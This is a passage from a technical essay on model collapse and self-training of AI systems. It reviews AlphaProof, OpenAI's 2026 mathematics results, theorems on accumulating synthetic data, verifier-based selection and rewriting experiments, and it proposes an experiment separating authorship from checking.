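AlphaProof started with much more human help than AlphaZero. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, first trained its network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. They also collected about a million problems in ordinary language, which another model translated into some 80 million formal ones.

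In the main training loop, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. A bad translation did no harm here, because if the translating model turned a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof could still learn by disproving it. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs this way, about a thousand for each human proof it started from.

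The loop ran for about 80,000 TPU-days (TPUs are Google's AI chips). During the run, AlphaProof settled a growing share of its training problems. Its scores on separate test problems also rose consistently from the level it had reached by imitating people. This is good evidence that a model can train for a long time on its own proofs without getting worse at proving things, though the test scores don't measure whether its proofs became more alike.

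At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. It took two to three days on each, generating many variants of the problem and training on them before returning to the original. On past Olympiad problems, this method raised the share solved from 44% to 58% but used about a thousand times as much computation per problem.

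The Olympiad problems were new to AlphaProof, but the organisers already knew the solutions. OpenAI's 2026 results go further because they concern open problems. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). All ten results had complete Lean proofs, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

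In October, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% of the results come with a complete Lean certificate. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results needed just one prompt to one AI agent.

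No human text contained these proofs, so a model's output can be more than a degraded copy of what people have written. The implications for training are less clear. OpenAI described the May model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model". These descriptions leave open how much of the training data came from people, how much came from other models, and whether proof checking supplied any of the rewards. Lean checked many of the finished proofs, but checking a finished proof is different from guiding the model as it learned.

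The October release does show how useful a checker would be in the next round of training. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Leech and colleagues, so it produced publishable results for roughly one in eleven. A developer who trained the next model on every attempt would be training it mostly on failures. Keeping only the results with complete certificates would leave about 156 pieces of correct mathematics that no person had written.

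### Logical checks and measurements

Games, programs and proofs are logical checks, meaning that their results follow from what is already given. The rules of Go and a list of moves determine the winner, and a program and its input determine the output. A measurement, by contrast, depends on something outside the computer. This morning's temperature in Oslo could have been higher or lower, and no calculation from the rules of Go or the axioms of mathematics would reveal it.

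Logical checks can still teach a model a great deal. The rules of chess take a few pages, but AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn what follows from them. A program with unlimited computing power could have worked out perfect play from the rules alone, but real computers are limited, so the model learns something from each result that it could not have predicted reliably. Logical checks thus turn computation into knowledge, but only about matters that the rules cover. A model trained with only a proof checker, for example, would not learn the melting point of a new alloy.

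Absolute Zero is almost entirely a system of logical checks. Its rule that a program must give the same output twice excludes most programs that depend on chance or the time of day. It rewards only correct answers, although running code can also produce measurements, such as the code's speed, which depends on the machine.

The distinction exposes a gap in Silver and Sutton's argument. Their most impressive examples, AlphaZero and AlphaProof, depend on logical checks. But their warning about the echo chamber concerns measurements, since people gave up old theories of nature when experiments gave unexpected results. Success with instant, error-free logical checks does not show that a training loop would work as well with sensors, which make errors, or experiments, which take time. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that even an AI-designed drug would need trials that "cannot be completed overnight".

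Simulation results can be mistaken for measurements. Silver and Sutton's examples of signals from the environment include both observed carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a material in a simulator. But a simulator only calculates the consequences of the equations people put into it. If those equations are wrong about a new alloy, the model will learn the same error, and rerunning the simulation will not correct it.

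### What people still supply

A common objection is that "zero data" is a misleading name, because the base model has already learned from so much human text. Absolute Zero's results depended heavily on the choice of base model. The programming exercises also raised the 14B model's mathematics score from 20.2 to 43.0, although it trained on none of the human-written mathematics problems normally used for this purpose. The loop probably made the model better at using knowledge it already had, rather than teaching it that much mathematics through puzzles about programs.

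Part of the reply is that AlphaZero had no base model trained on human data, so such data are not always necessary, even at the start. That reply works for board games, but Silver and Sutton concede much of the objection for language. They write that game-playing systems never extended to open-ended problems, and they credit human data with giving language models their breadth.

The better reply is that starting with human text is different from needing a continuing supply of it. On the human-text view, a model will get worse without new human writing, however much it has already learned from. The models that Nakamura and colleagues tested also started with human text, but they got slightly worse when trained on their own unchecked text, while Absolute Zero's models got better. A human-trained base model therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although the two experiments differed in their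 training methods as well as in the presence of a checker. The objection refutes the slogan, but checks alone may still be enough to keep a model stable after a human start.

A second objection is that the checks are human products too. People devised Go, Python and Lean, and AlphaProof's training problems began as a million human ones. But people can write a rule without knowing all its consequences. They played Go for thousands of years without finding some of the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer. The rules of Go can also determine the winner of any number of games without becoming less accurate, whereas a fixed collection of games contains only the moves its players made.

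The objection has more force when applied to what a check means. Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to make sure the statement expresses the original problem. For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand. Leech and colleagues likewise treat the match between formal and original statements in OpenAI's October release as separate from the proof certificates. A mistranslated problem is still a valid training exercise, but its proof does not answer the mathematician's original question.

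People also supply most of the judgement about which problems are worth solving. A proof checker would accept "1 + 1 = 2", "2 + 1 = 3" and so on forever, and a model trained on such proofs would learn true theorems but no interesting ones. Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste as an open research question. AlphaProof avoided the question by starting from problems that people had already thought worth setting. Absolute Zero used difficulty as a substitute for taste, although a problem can be hard without being worth solving.

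## The case that the mixture of old and new data decides

The first two views both require a continuing supply of new data from outside the loop, either human text or results from a checker. Supporters of the third view argue that a developer who keeps the original data can go on adding synthetic data without ruining the model, even if nothing new arrives from outside. They point out that in the worst cases of collapse, such as the replacing loop that Shumailov and colleagues ran, the developer discards the original data after the first round.

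### Why old data limit the error

Suppose we estimate the mean of a bell curve by averaging 100 numbers drawn from it. This average misses the true mean by a random error, e₁. The model then produces 100 new numbers centred on that average, and their average differs from the first by a further error, e₂.

If we discard the old numbers every round, the total error after n rounds is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. These errors are independent and about equally large, so the expected squared error is n times what it was after the first round.

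If we keep the old numbers, the second estimate is the average of all 200. The new batch makes up half of the data, so only half of its error counts. In the third round the new batch makes up a third, and so on. The total error is

e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n,

and the expected squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times that of the first round. However many terms we add, this sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

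Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same result for linear regression. With d inputs, T examples per round and noise of variance σ² in the labels, the first round's error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). After n rounds, replacing the data multiplies this error by n, as earlier work had shown, and accumulating data multiplies it by the sum above. They also considered a loop that discards its old data but generates enough synthetic data each round to match the size of the accumulated set. Its error grows slowly but without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

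| Rounds | Replacing | Replacing with a growing synthetic set | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

The amount of data therefore explains only part of the benefit. The rest comes from keeping the old batches, which hold each new estimate close to the previous one. This limits further drift but doesn't correct the first error, e₁, which keeps its full weight in every later estimate.

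### Tests on stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the idea on small language models, using the machine-written TinyStories as their original data. In each round they generated 470 million tokens of new stories, as many as in the original data. They either replaced the old stories with the new ones or kept both, then trained a new model from scratch. The table gives perplexities calculated from their published results.

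| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, replacing | Round 4, accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 6.2 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| The same, at temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 337 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2, 12 million weights | 7.8 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 5.5 | 9.3 | 4.9 |

When the training set grew but was fully synthetic, the first model reached 8.8 in round 4. This is between the other two results, as the theory predicts. The most impressive result is from the low-temperature run, where replacing the old data ruined the model but accumulating data kept it stable, even though the synthetic stories were much less varied.

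The small improvements under accumulation probably come from extra training. By round 4 the accumulated set was four times as large as the original, so the model took four times as many training steps. A further test with a fifth of the stories suggests how much this matters. One pass over those stories gave a perplexity of 12.9, and accumulating three synthetic batches lowered it to 9.8. Three passes over the original stories alone lowered it to 7.3, with less training than accumulation took.

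Accumulation also worked for a model that generates the shapes of molecules, whose error stayed roughly constant over eight rounds. It worked less well for images of faces, where the error rose slowly. The generated faces still varied in major ways, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them.

### When the real share shrinks

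If every round adds the same amount of data, the original data make up 1% of the accumulated set after 100 rounds, and their share keeps falling. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, asked whether the original data still protect the model. Their theorem covers models that generate whole new examples, whereas in the regression theorem the model only supplies new labels for the same inputs.

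They proved that with n examples per round, the model's parameters stay, with high probability, within a distance of their true values proportional to 1/√n. The number of rounds does not appear in this bound and only affects how large n must be. That requirement grows slowly, so going from a thousand rounds to a million would require at most about 14 times as many examples per round.

The theorem assumes that the model family includes the true distribution and that small changes in the parameters make only small changes in the probabilities. Without the second assumption, keeping the original data may not help. In one of Barzilai and Shamir's counterexamples, the true data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and collapse happens in three steps:

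1. The first model ends its range at the largest number in the data, just below 1. In this family of models, shortening the range automatically moves a tiny probability to the region between 2 and 3.
2. The model generates its batch. However large the batch is, there is a fixed chance that at least one number lands between 2 and 3.
3. The family also allows a very narrow spike in that region. Maximum likelihood places the spike on the stray number, which makes that number enormously probable. To get a spike that narrow, the model has to move a substantial share of its probability away from the true range.

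The second model is then badly wrong, even though its training set still contains all the original data. Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that the example is artificial and think neural networks approximately satisfy their smoothness assumptions. But the theorem does not cover models that cannot represent human writing exactly, which includes all language models, or text generated at a lower temperature, which developers often use.

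Kanabar and Gastpar (2026), in *Model Non-Collapse*, studied training loops that receive some fresh real data in every round, without labels to show which data are real. The task is to estimate the probabilities of a fixed list of outcomes, such as the words in a vocabulary. If a share α of a batch of n items is real, labels would let a statistician use all nα real items, but the unlabeled batch is only about as useful as nα² items known to be real. For example, a batch of 10,000 items that is 10% real contains 1,000 real items but is roughly as useful as 100.

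The reason is that an outcome's frequency in the mixed batch is about

αp + (1 − α)p̂,

where p is its true probability and p̂ is the previous model's estimate. Anyone who knows α can subtract the model's part and divide by α to recover p. But dividing by α also magnifies the sampling error, and the squared error grows by a factor of 1/α².

If the share of real data stays above some fixed level, missing labels worsen the results by only a constant factor, and Kanabar and Gastpar conclude that the loop avoids collapse in every accepted sense. If the share shrinks towards zero, this penalty can grow without limit. Provenance labels are therefore valuable even if human authorship has no special importance, because they save the developer from separating real and generated data statistically.

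Larger batches can make up for a falling share of real data. In simulations for *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), the batch size grew with the cube of the round number while the share of real data fell rapidly, and the final error was still lower than the first round's. A small share of a fast-growing batch can still contain more real examples each round. Accumulating old data helped when the batch size was fixed, but it didn't always help when batches grew.

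### How much weight real data should get

A developer can also give real and synthetic data different weights. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that when a training loop uses equal amounts of both, the best weight for the real data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

The example of the mean shows where this number comes from. Suppose that each round uses one new real batch and one synthetic batch from the previous model, then discards both. Let w be the weight of the real batch, and V the long-run squared error, measured so that one real batch on its own gives an error of 1. The synthetic batch inherits the previous model's error, V, and adds sampling error of its own, so

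V = w² + (1 − w)²(V + 1).

V is smallest when w is 0.618, and its value there is also 0.618. Equal weights give 0.667, and ignoring the synthetic data gives 1. So with the best weight, the synthetic data reduce the error by 38%, because they preserve some information from real batches that the loop has discarded. Keeping the real batches would preserve much more of it. After ten rounds, the ten real batches would give an error of 0.1 without any synthetic data.

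The best weight on real data depends on the model. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) again finds the golden ratio for one kind of regression with more parameters than examples, but for another kind it finds only that the real share should be at least half. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proved that a loop stays near the best possible model if its first model is good enough and the real share is large enough. A survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), notes that the largest safe share of synthetic data varies by task.

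Mixing can also give worse results than leaving the synthetic data out. Dohmatob and colleagues found this when they repeatedly mixed real and synthetic data in equal parts, even with synthetic data that were good to begin with.

### One outside data point

In Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, the required amount of outside data falls to a single point per round. *Physical Review Letters* published the work in May 2026, with Di Sarra as a fourth author. It concerns exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve, coin tosses and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts. They all have the form

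f(s | θ) = exp(Σₐ θₐφₐ(s)) / Z(θ).

Here s is a data point, the φₐ are features of it, the θₐ are the model's parameters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A coin toss needs only one feature, whether the coin landed heads. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make each feature's expected value under the model equal to its average in the data.

This matching leads to collapse when the model produces all its own training data. If 60 of 100 tosses land heads, the fitted model gives heads a probability of 0.6, so its next 100 tosses should contain 60 heads on average. If they contain 57 instead, the next model gives heads a probability of 0.57, and the probability has no tendency to return to 0.6. Such a process is called a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its present one.

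The share of heads drifts until it reaches 0% or 100% and then stays there, because a model that produces only heads leaves only heads to learn from. A loop that starts with 60 heads in 100 has a 60% chance of ending with all heads and a 40% chance of ending with all tails.

Now suppose that in every round we add one toss of a real coin to the model's own M tosses. That toss moves the estimate only about 1/M of the remaining distance towards the truth. The random sampling errors are much larger, about 1/√M per round, but they partly cancel across rounds. Over M rounds, both effects become large enough to matter, whatever the size of M. One real toss per round can therefore prevent collapse even if the model's own tosses outnumber it a million to one. Adding a real toss in only one round would not prevent collapse, because the estimate would go back to wandering afterwards.

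Jangjoo and colleagues also worked out where the model spends its time in the long run. Without a prior belief, the probability of finding it at parameters θ is proportional to

exp(−2m · D(q‖θ)),

where m is the number of outside points per round, q is the distribution they come from, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model is from q.

A model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be inaccurate. For a fair coin and one outside toss per round, the formula implies that the model's probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The typical error falls to about 3.5 percentage points only with 100 outside tosses per round. Rare outcomes are represented even less accurately. With one outside sample per round, an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand arrives from outside about once in a thousand rounds, and then usually disappears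 again within about ten.

A prior can also prevent collapse. A prior is a preference for some parameter values over others that the developer builds into the fitting procedure. It works like a few imaginary data points that stay the same in every round. Regularisation, a common technique that discourages extreme parameters, has the same effect. In a model of interacting two-valued variables, a bell-curve prior prevented collapse.

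For the Poisson distribution, adding one outside data point per round helped, but an exponential prior did not, because it favours values near zero, where the training loop was already heading. Even a prior that works keeps the model near the developer's assumptions, which may be wrong.

### How the outside point became human-made

King's College London's press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), described the remedy as one data point "from the outside world". Foffano, in *Lost in Retraining*, an article for the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, wrote of new data that the same model had not generated. But Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* called the remedy "a single human-made data point", and Caswell, in *The internet is full of AI slop* (2026), credited "tiny amounts of real human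 data".

The mathematics doesn't require the outside points to come from a person. They can come from a thermometer, or even from an unrelated model, though that would pull the loop towards that model's errors. Roudi told Live Science that the point should have a link to a "ground truth" that is "independently verifiable". Roudi's example was an image that a person had classified correctly, so the confusion about whether a person is needed is understandable.

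Jangjoo and colleagues write that the effect depends on the model and the outside source, so King's College London's claim that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases" is too strong. If the outside coin always lands heads, for instance, tails will still disappear. They also caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. The press release mentions similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, but tests on larger networks are left to future work.

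### Is bounded error enough?

Accumulating data can limit the error without improving the model. In the regression theorem, the error rises after the first round and never comes back down. Kanabar and Gastpar derive a similar bound for simple accumulation without fresh real data, and remark that it would be better to use only the first batch. Accumulation may make synthetic data fairly harmless, but a developer who wants a better model needs something else, such as a verifier to filter the data.

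Whether the accumulating loop has "collapsed" depends on the definition. After ten rounds its error is 1.55 times the first round's, which is collapse if any increase counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* instead compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. Ten batches of real data would bring the error down to about 0.1 times the first round's, so by that standard the loop's error is about 15 times what it should be.

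A single paper can also use more than one definition of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues define early and late collapse, and they also prove that the expected distance between the fitted bell curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this distance grows because the mean drifts, rather than because the tails disappear. A method that fixes one of these problems might not fix the other.

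Schaeffer and colleagues take the threat to rare cases seriously, but they think the most alarming predictions are unrealistic because developers do not delete all their old data. They note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, though a growing dataset doesn't show that a developer has kept everything. Real pipelines fall between replacing old data and accumulating it, since developers filter old text and can train on only a limited amount. In the example of the mean, suppose a developer keeps every batch but trains each model on a random sample the size of one batch. The error still has a limit, but that limit is about three times the first round's error instead of 1.64 times.

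Discarding old data does not always make a model worse either. AlphaGo Zero did so and improved steadily. The theorems about accumulation cover only loops without an outside signal, so they cannot show that the mixture of data matters most in loops that have one.

They also assume that the truth stays the same. Suppose the true mean rises by 0.01 every round. After 100 rounds, an accumulating loop without fresh data is still centred on its original estimate, so it is off by about 1, plus its sampling error. Adding fresh real data every round would help, but if the developer weighted every batch equally, the average would still lag by about 0.5. Old data reduce random error in the estimate but also slow its response to real changes.

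## Tests that separate who wrote the data from how useful it is

In experiments such as the OLMo-2 control run, the author and the content of the training data changed at the same time. To find out whether authorship itself matters, researchers would have to keep the content fixed and change only the writer. Nobody has yet done this over several rounds of self-training, but experiments with images, rewritten web pages and machine-written answers each address part of the question.

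### Real data that nobody wrote

Alemohammad and colleagues worked mainly with images, and their real data included photographs of faces and scans of handwritten digits. When they kept a fixed set of real images in the loop, the generated images still lost quality or variety, but more slowly. With enough new real data in every round, neither declined, and the loop reached the same result regardless of the first model.

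A photograph records the light that reached a camera. People chose what to photograph, when to photograph it, and which photographs to collect, so human decisions shape the data, but nobody composed the faces or described them in words. The digits are a weaker example because people wrote them by hand. The result counts against the idea that every loop needs human writing, although it comes from models that produce no language.

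Keeping old data as new data is added limits the error but, in theory, still leaves it above the first model's. According to *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, as of 2024 researchers had found no way to avoid this in a loop without outside knowledge. Corrections can also supply that knowledge. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), a person or a program with expert knowledge can correct the synthetic data before the next model trains on it.

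Briesch and colleagues generated their logical expressions with a program, and fresh expressions from it still slowed the loss of variety. Over 50 rounds, variety fell by about 36% when fresh expressions made up 1% or less of each round's new data, and by about 11% when they made up 25%. The result also depended on the content of the first batch. The same program wrote both starting batches, but when the replacing loop began with only false expressions instead of true ones, it ended with only false ones.

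### When a machine rewrites human pages

Developers now often have a model rewrite web pages before using them as training data. The wording then comes from the model, but most of the content still comes from people.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on various mixtures of web text and machine text. In the main experiments, the language model Mistral 7B produced all the machine text. It rewrote web pages as encyclopedia-style prose or as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. Kang and colleagues then measured how well the trained models predicted text from other sources.

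Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text, and were projected to fall behind at larger model sizes. But models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster when data was plentiful. Models trained only on the textbooks did notably worse than models trained on web text, and those trained on a mixture that was two-thirds textbooks still did worse.

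Mistral wrote both the rewrites and the textbooks, so machine authorship cannot explain the difference between them. The most likely explanation is that each rewrite was based on a human document, though the two kinds of text also differed in style. Rewrites by a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights were better training data than those by a 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version brought no further improvement and did worse in the encyclopedia style. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it cannot show whether rewriting stays harmless when each model rewrites the last one's output.

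*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, came closer to changing only who wrote the data. Every model in the comparison below had a billion weights and trained on 20 billion tokens. Half of those tokens were high-quality web text that was the same for every model, and the other half varied. The scores are averages over 14 standard tests.

| Other half of the training data | Average score (%) |
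|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45.6 |
| The same ordinary text, rewritten by a model | 48.6 |
| The high-quality text again | 45.5 |
| The high-quality text, rewritten by a model | 49.2 |

Replacing ordinary pages with machine-written versions of the same pages raised the score by three points. If human authorship were valuable in itself, the score should have fallen, unless the rewriting brought some larger benefit. It may have, because a rewriting model also removes clutter, changes the style and can add its own knowledge. DatologyAI acknowledges the problem of added knowledge in a related test, where a model wrote continuations for paragraphs that had been cut in half. Training on the continuations gave the same score as training on the missing human halves, 46.2%, but the model that wrote the continuations had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens.

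Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, removed most of this advantage. They trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of educational web pages, all from archives dated before 2023 to limit machine text. The rewriter then turned those pages into tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations and lists of questions and answers. They trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the pages and the rewrites.

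At every model size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion weights, the best mixture of original pages and rewrites beat the original pages alone, however many passes the model made over them. The best share of rewrites grew with the computing budget. For the largest model, it rose from 13% at a budget of three passes over the original pages to 71% at 24 passes. On question answering, though, the original pages alone gave better results up to a budget of six passes.

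Roberts and colleagues taught the rewriter its task using a stronger model's (GLM-5.2's) rewrites of 1,000 documents. These contained only about 7 million tokens, so they are unlikely to have supplied much knowledge of the world. Rewriting more plausibly helps because a model learns more from seeing a fact in several forms than from seeing the same sentence again. Models trained only on the original pages began to overfit (to memorise the training text at the expense of performance on new text) after about three passes. Rewriting therefore makes better use of existing human documents, but this does not show that rewrites could replace new ones, because a rewriter cannot report an event that none of its sources mention.

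### Selecting answers by their correctness

Rewriting a text changes its author but keeps most of its content. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) did roughly the opposite by keeping a machine as the author and using a verifier to change which answers entered the training set.

In their theory, the questions come from the real distribution and a model supplies yes-or-no answers, a share p of which are wrong. A verifier keeps each correct answer with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. The ratio of correct to wrong answers among those it keeps is therefore

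(1 − p)φ : pψ.

Correct answers are in the majority if p is below the breakdown point,

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, the next model gets every answer right below this point, but above it the model learns the opposite of the right answers and gets every one wrong.

A verifier that keeps everything has φ = ψ, so p* is 1/2. If it keeps 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, p* rises to 0.75, so a model that is wrong 70% of the time could, in theory, produce a perfect successor. The verifier does not need access to the correct answers. In the main example, it is another classifier, which keeps the answers that match its own.

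Real training sets are finite, and a flawed verifier's mistakes accumulate in them. In a simulation where the verifier was wrong in about one case in twelve, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more. The simple version of the theorem also assumes that the verifier accepts both kinds of wrong answer at the same rate, and it covers only one round. The questions are always real, so it cannot show whether a model that also generates its questions would keep them varied.

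Feng and colleagues first tested the idea on arithmetic. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space in five directions. Its answers were within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases. The candidate it gave the highest probability was that accurate in only 19.2% of cases, so the model's probabilities often failed to identify a good answer when it had produced one.

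The verifier compared each answer with the true eigenvalues, which a computer can calculate exactly. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that had written them, even though it had 50 times as many training examples. Training only on the answers that passed the check nearly doubled accuracy.

Feng and colleagues also weakened the verifier on purpose by letting some wrong answers through at random. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the old one once p* reached about 0.65, meaning the verifier accepted every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. They describe this value as close to the generator's error rate, where the theory predicts the change. But the generator's accuracy was 20.2%, so its error rate was about 0.80 and the agreement looks rough.

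People wrote none of the matrices or answers in this experiment, yet the data's usefulness varied enormously, partly depending on the model being trained. Feng and colleagues used a million of the generator's answers to train existing models further. One that had scored 62% (now with a 2% tolerance) rose to as much as 83%, depending on how they had chosen the answers. Another that had scored 93% fell to between 76% and 87%. A detector that correctly labelled every answer "machine-written" could not have predicted which model would benefit.

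### Machine summaries against human summaries

The second experiment by Feng and colleagues includes a direct comparison with human writing. It used 307,000 English news articles, each with a professionally written summary. They trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of these pairs and had it summarise all the articles. They then selected some of the machine summaries and trained a new copy of Llama-2 on them.

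They compared three verifiers:

- **The human summary.** A program counted the words that the machine summary shared with the human one, using a measure called Rouge-1, and kept the summaries with the most overlap.
- **A stronger model.** Llama 3, which they had trained on the full human set, kept the summaries that it found most probable.
- **The generator itself.** Llama-2 kept the summaries that it found most probable.

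A model trained on the best eighth of the machine summaries, about 38,000 selected with the human summary as the verifier, outperformed one trained on all 307,000 human summaries. This is hard to reconcile with the view that training text must come from people.

However, Feng and colleagues still used human writing as the standard for choosing the training text, and they scored the final models by their overlap with human summaries. The method therefore selected machine summaries for the same quality that the test measured. It probably also favoured articles that are easy to summarise predictably. To separate these effects, they would have needed to train another model on the human summaries of the same 38,000 articles.

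The other two verifiers made their selections without access to the human summaries. Llama 3's selection did about as well as a random one, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator. The generator's own selection led to an improvement. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to the articles, most of which had not been in the generator's original training set. If so, part of the improvement again came from outside information, in this case from the articles rather than the summaries.

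The paper's slogan, "verification is all you need", covers two different situations. For eigenvalues, a program can check the answers without any human text. For summaries, the best verifier needed a professional summary of every article, so the experiment shows that selection helps, but the method would save a developer no human work.

### Selecting text by its source

*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) tests whether selecting synthetic text by its apparent source slows collapse, as it should if authorship is a good guide to usefulness. In each of three rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, wrote 160 short texts about financial risk, and Armstrong kept 80 of them to train the next version.

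One rule kept the 80 texts that a source detector, trained to distinguish among seven language models and human writers, was least confident about assigning to any one source. The other rule kept the 80 texts with the lowest perplexity under a smaller Qwen model, which never changed. Armstrong ran each rule with five random seeds and measured the resulting models' perplexity on 200 human-written paragraphs from before 2020.

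| Rule | Runs | Average rise in perplexity per round |
|---|---|---|
| Source detector | 5 | 7.37 |
| Reference model's perplexity | 5 | 7.54 |
| Random choice | 3 | 7.39 |

The difference between the first two rules could easily be due to chance. If we shuffled the ten results between the rules at random, we would get a difference at least this large about three-quarters of the time (p = 0.746). The rules did select different texts, with only 36 or 37 of the 80 in common on average. The perplexity rule did better in the first round with all five seeds, but the advantage did not last.

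This is weak evidence about human authorship, because the model in the loop wrote every candidate. Armstrong compared machine texts that looked more typical of a known source with machine texts that looked less typical. The perplexity rule also did not check correctness, because it favoured text to which another model assigned high probability, and that could include fluent mistakes.

The experiment could also detect only large differences. Armstrong calculated that it had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.5 points per round, a fifth of the total rate of decline, but only a 16% chance of detecting a difference of half a point. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 points in favour of the perplexity rule to 1.27 points in favour of the source rule, so the results do not show that the two rules are equally good.

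Armstrong's tests of the detectors are more informative. A classifier was 98.7% accurate at identifying which of the seven models had written a text, but only 29.0% accurate after another model rewrote the text in a different style. Machine text could still be told from human text almost perfectly, though this task may have been easier because the human examples were extracts from company reports and the machine ones were summaries. A filter that rejects machine text would probably also reject rewritten web pages like those that improved Roberts and colleagues' models.

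### The missing experiment

An experiment could separate the effects of authorship and checking by comparing checked and unchecked text from both people and a language model. Worked solutions to mathematics problems would be suitable, since a program can check the final answers. People and the language model would solve the same problems. This language model should be unrelated to the one being trained on its own output. Otherwise, the human and machine solutions would differ in their independence from the trained model as well as in who wrote them.

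Researchers would then make four sets of equal size. The two checked sets would contain only solutions with correct answers. The two unchecked sets would contain the same share of wrong answers, perhaps 30%, so that neither author had an advantage in accuracy. In every round, the model in the loop would train on its own output plus new examples from one of the four sets. Researchers would use the same proportions and treat old data the same way for all four.

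| Added solutions | If human text matters most | If an outside signal matters most | If the mixture matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, checked | Stable | Stable and accurate | Stable |
| Human, unchecked | Stable | Pulled towards the wrong answers | Stable |
| Machine, checked | Gets worse | Stable and accurate | Stable |
| Machine, unchecked | Gets worse | Pulled towards the wrong answers | Stable |

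The most informative comparison is between unchecked human solutions and checked machine solutions, because the first two views imply opposite rankings. If the mixture matters most, the choice of set should matter less than how much old data the developer keeps. Researchers could test this by rerunning all four versions in a loop that replaces its data. They should also measure accuracy on new problems and the variety of methods, since perplexity on human text would favour the human sets.

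Some of the tools for these tests already exist. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains a rewriter with a reward for staying close to the source's meaning, preserving its structure and limiting length. Such a rewriter could produce machine-written versions of human solutions with nearly the same content. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) varies both rewriting and document quality, using Portuguese web pages. But its quality scores measure educational and scientific value, so a page could score well and still be wrong.

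Variety would be the hardest thing to equalise, because people would probably use a wider range of methods than one language model. Trimming the human solutions to match would remove something that supporters of human text value, so researchers could run the experiment both with and without trimming. If the human solutions did better only when untrimmed, their advantage would come from their variety, which a more varied group of machines might also be able to supply.

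## Whether a model can check itself

If a model could judge its own answers well enough, a self-training loop would need neither new human text nor an outside signal. The model would write several answers, keep the ones it rated highest, and learn from them. This check would require only computing time, and it would work on questions that no program can grade and few people can answer.

### What a model can learn from its own output

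The standard argument against this idea is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let W be a fact about the world, M a model that has learned something about W, and M′ a new model trained on M's output. If M′ depends on W only through M, then

I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Sampling, ranking and discarding M's output are all forms of processing, so none of them can make M′ better informed about W than M was.

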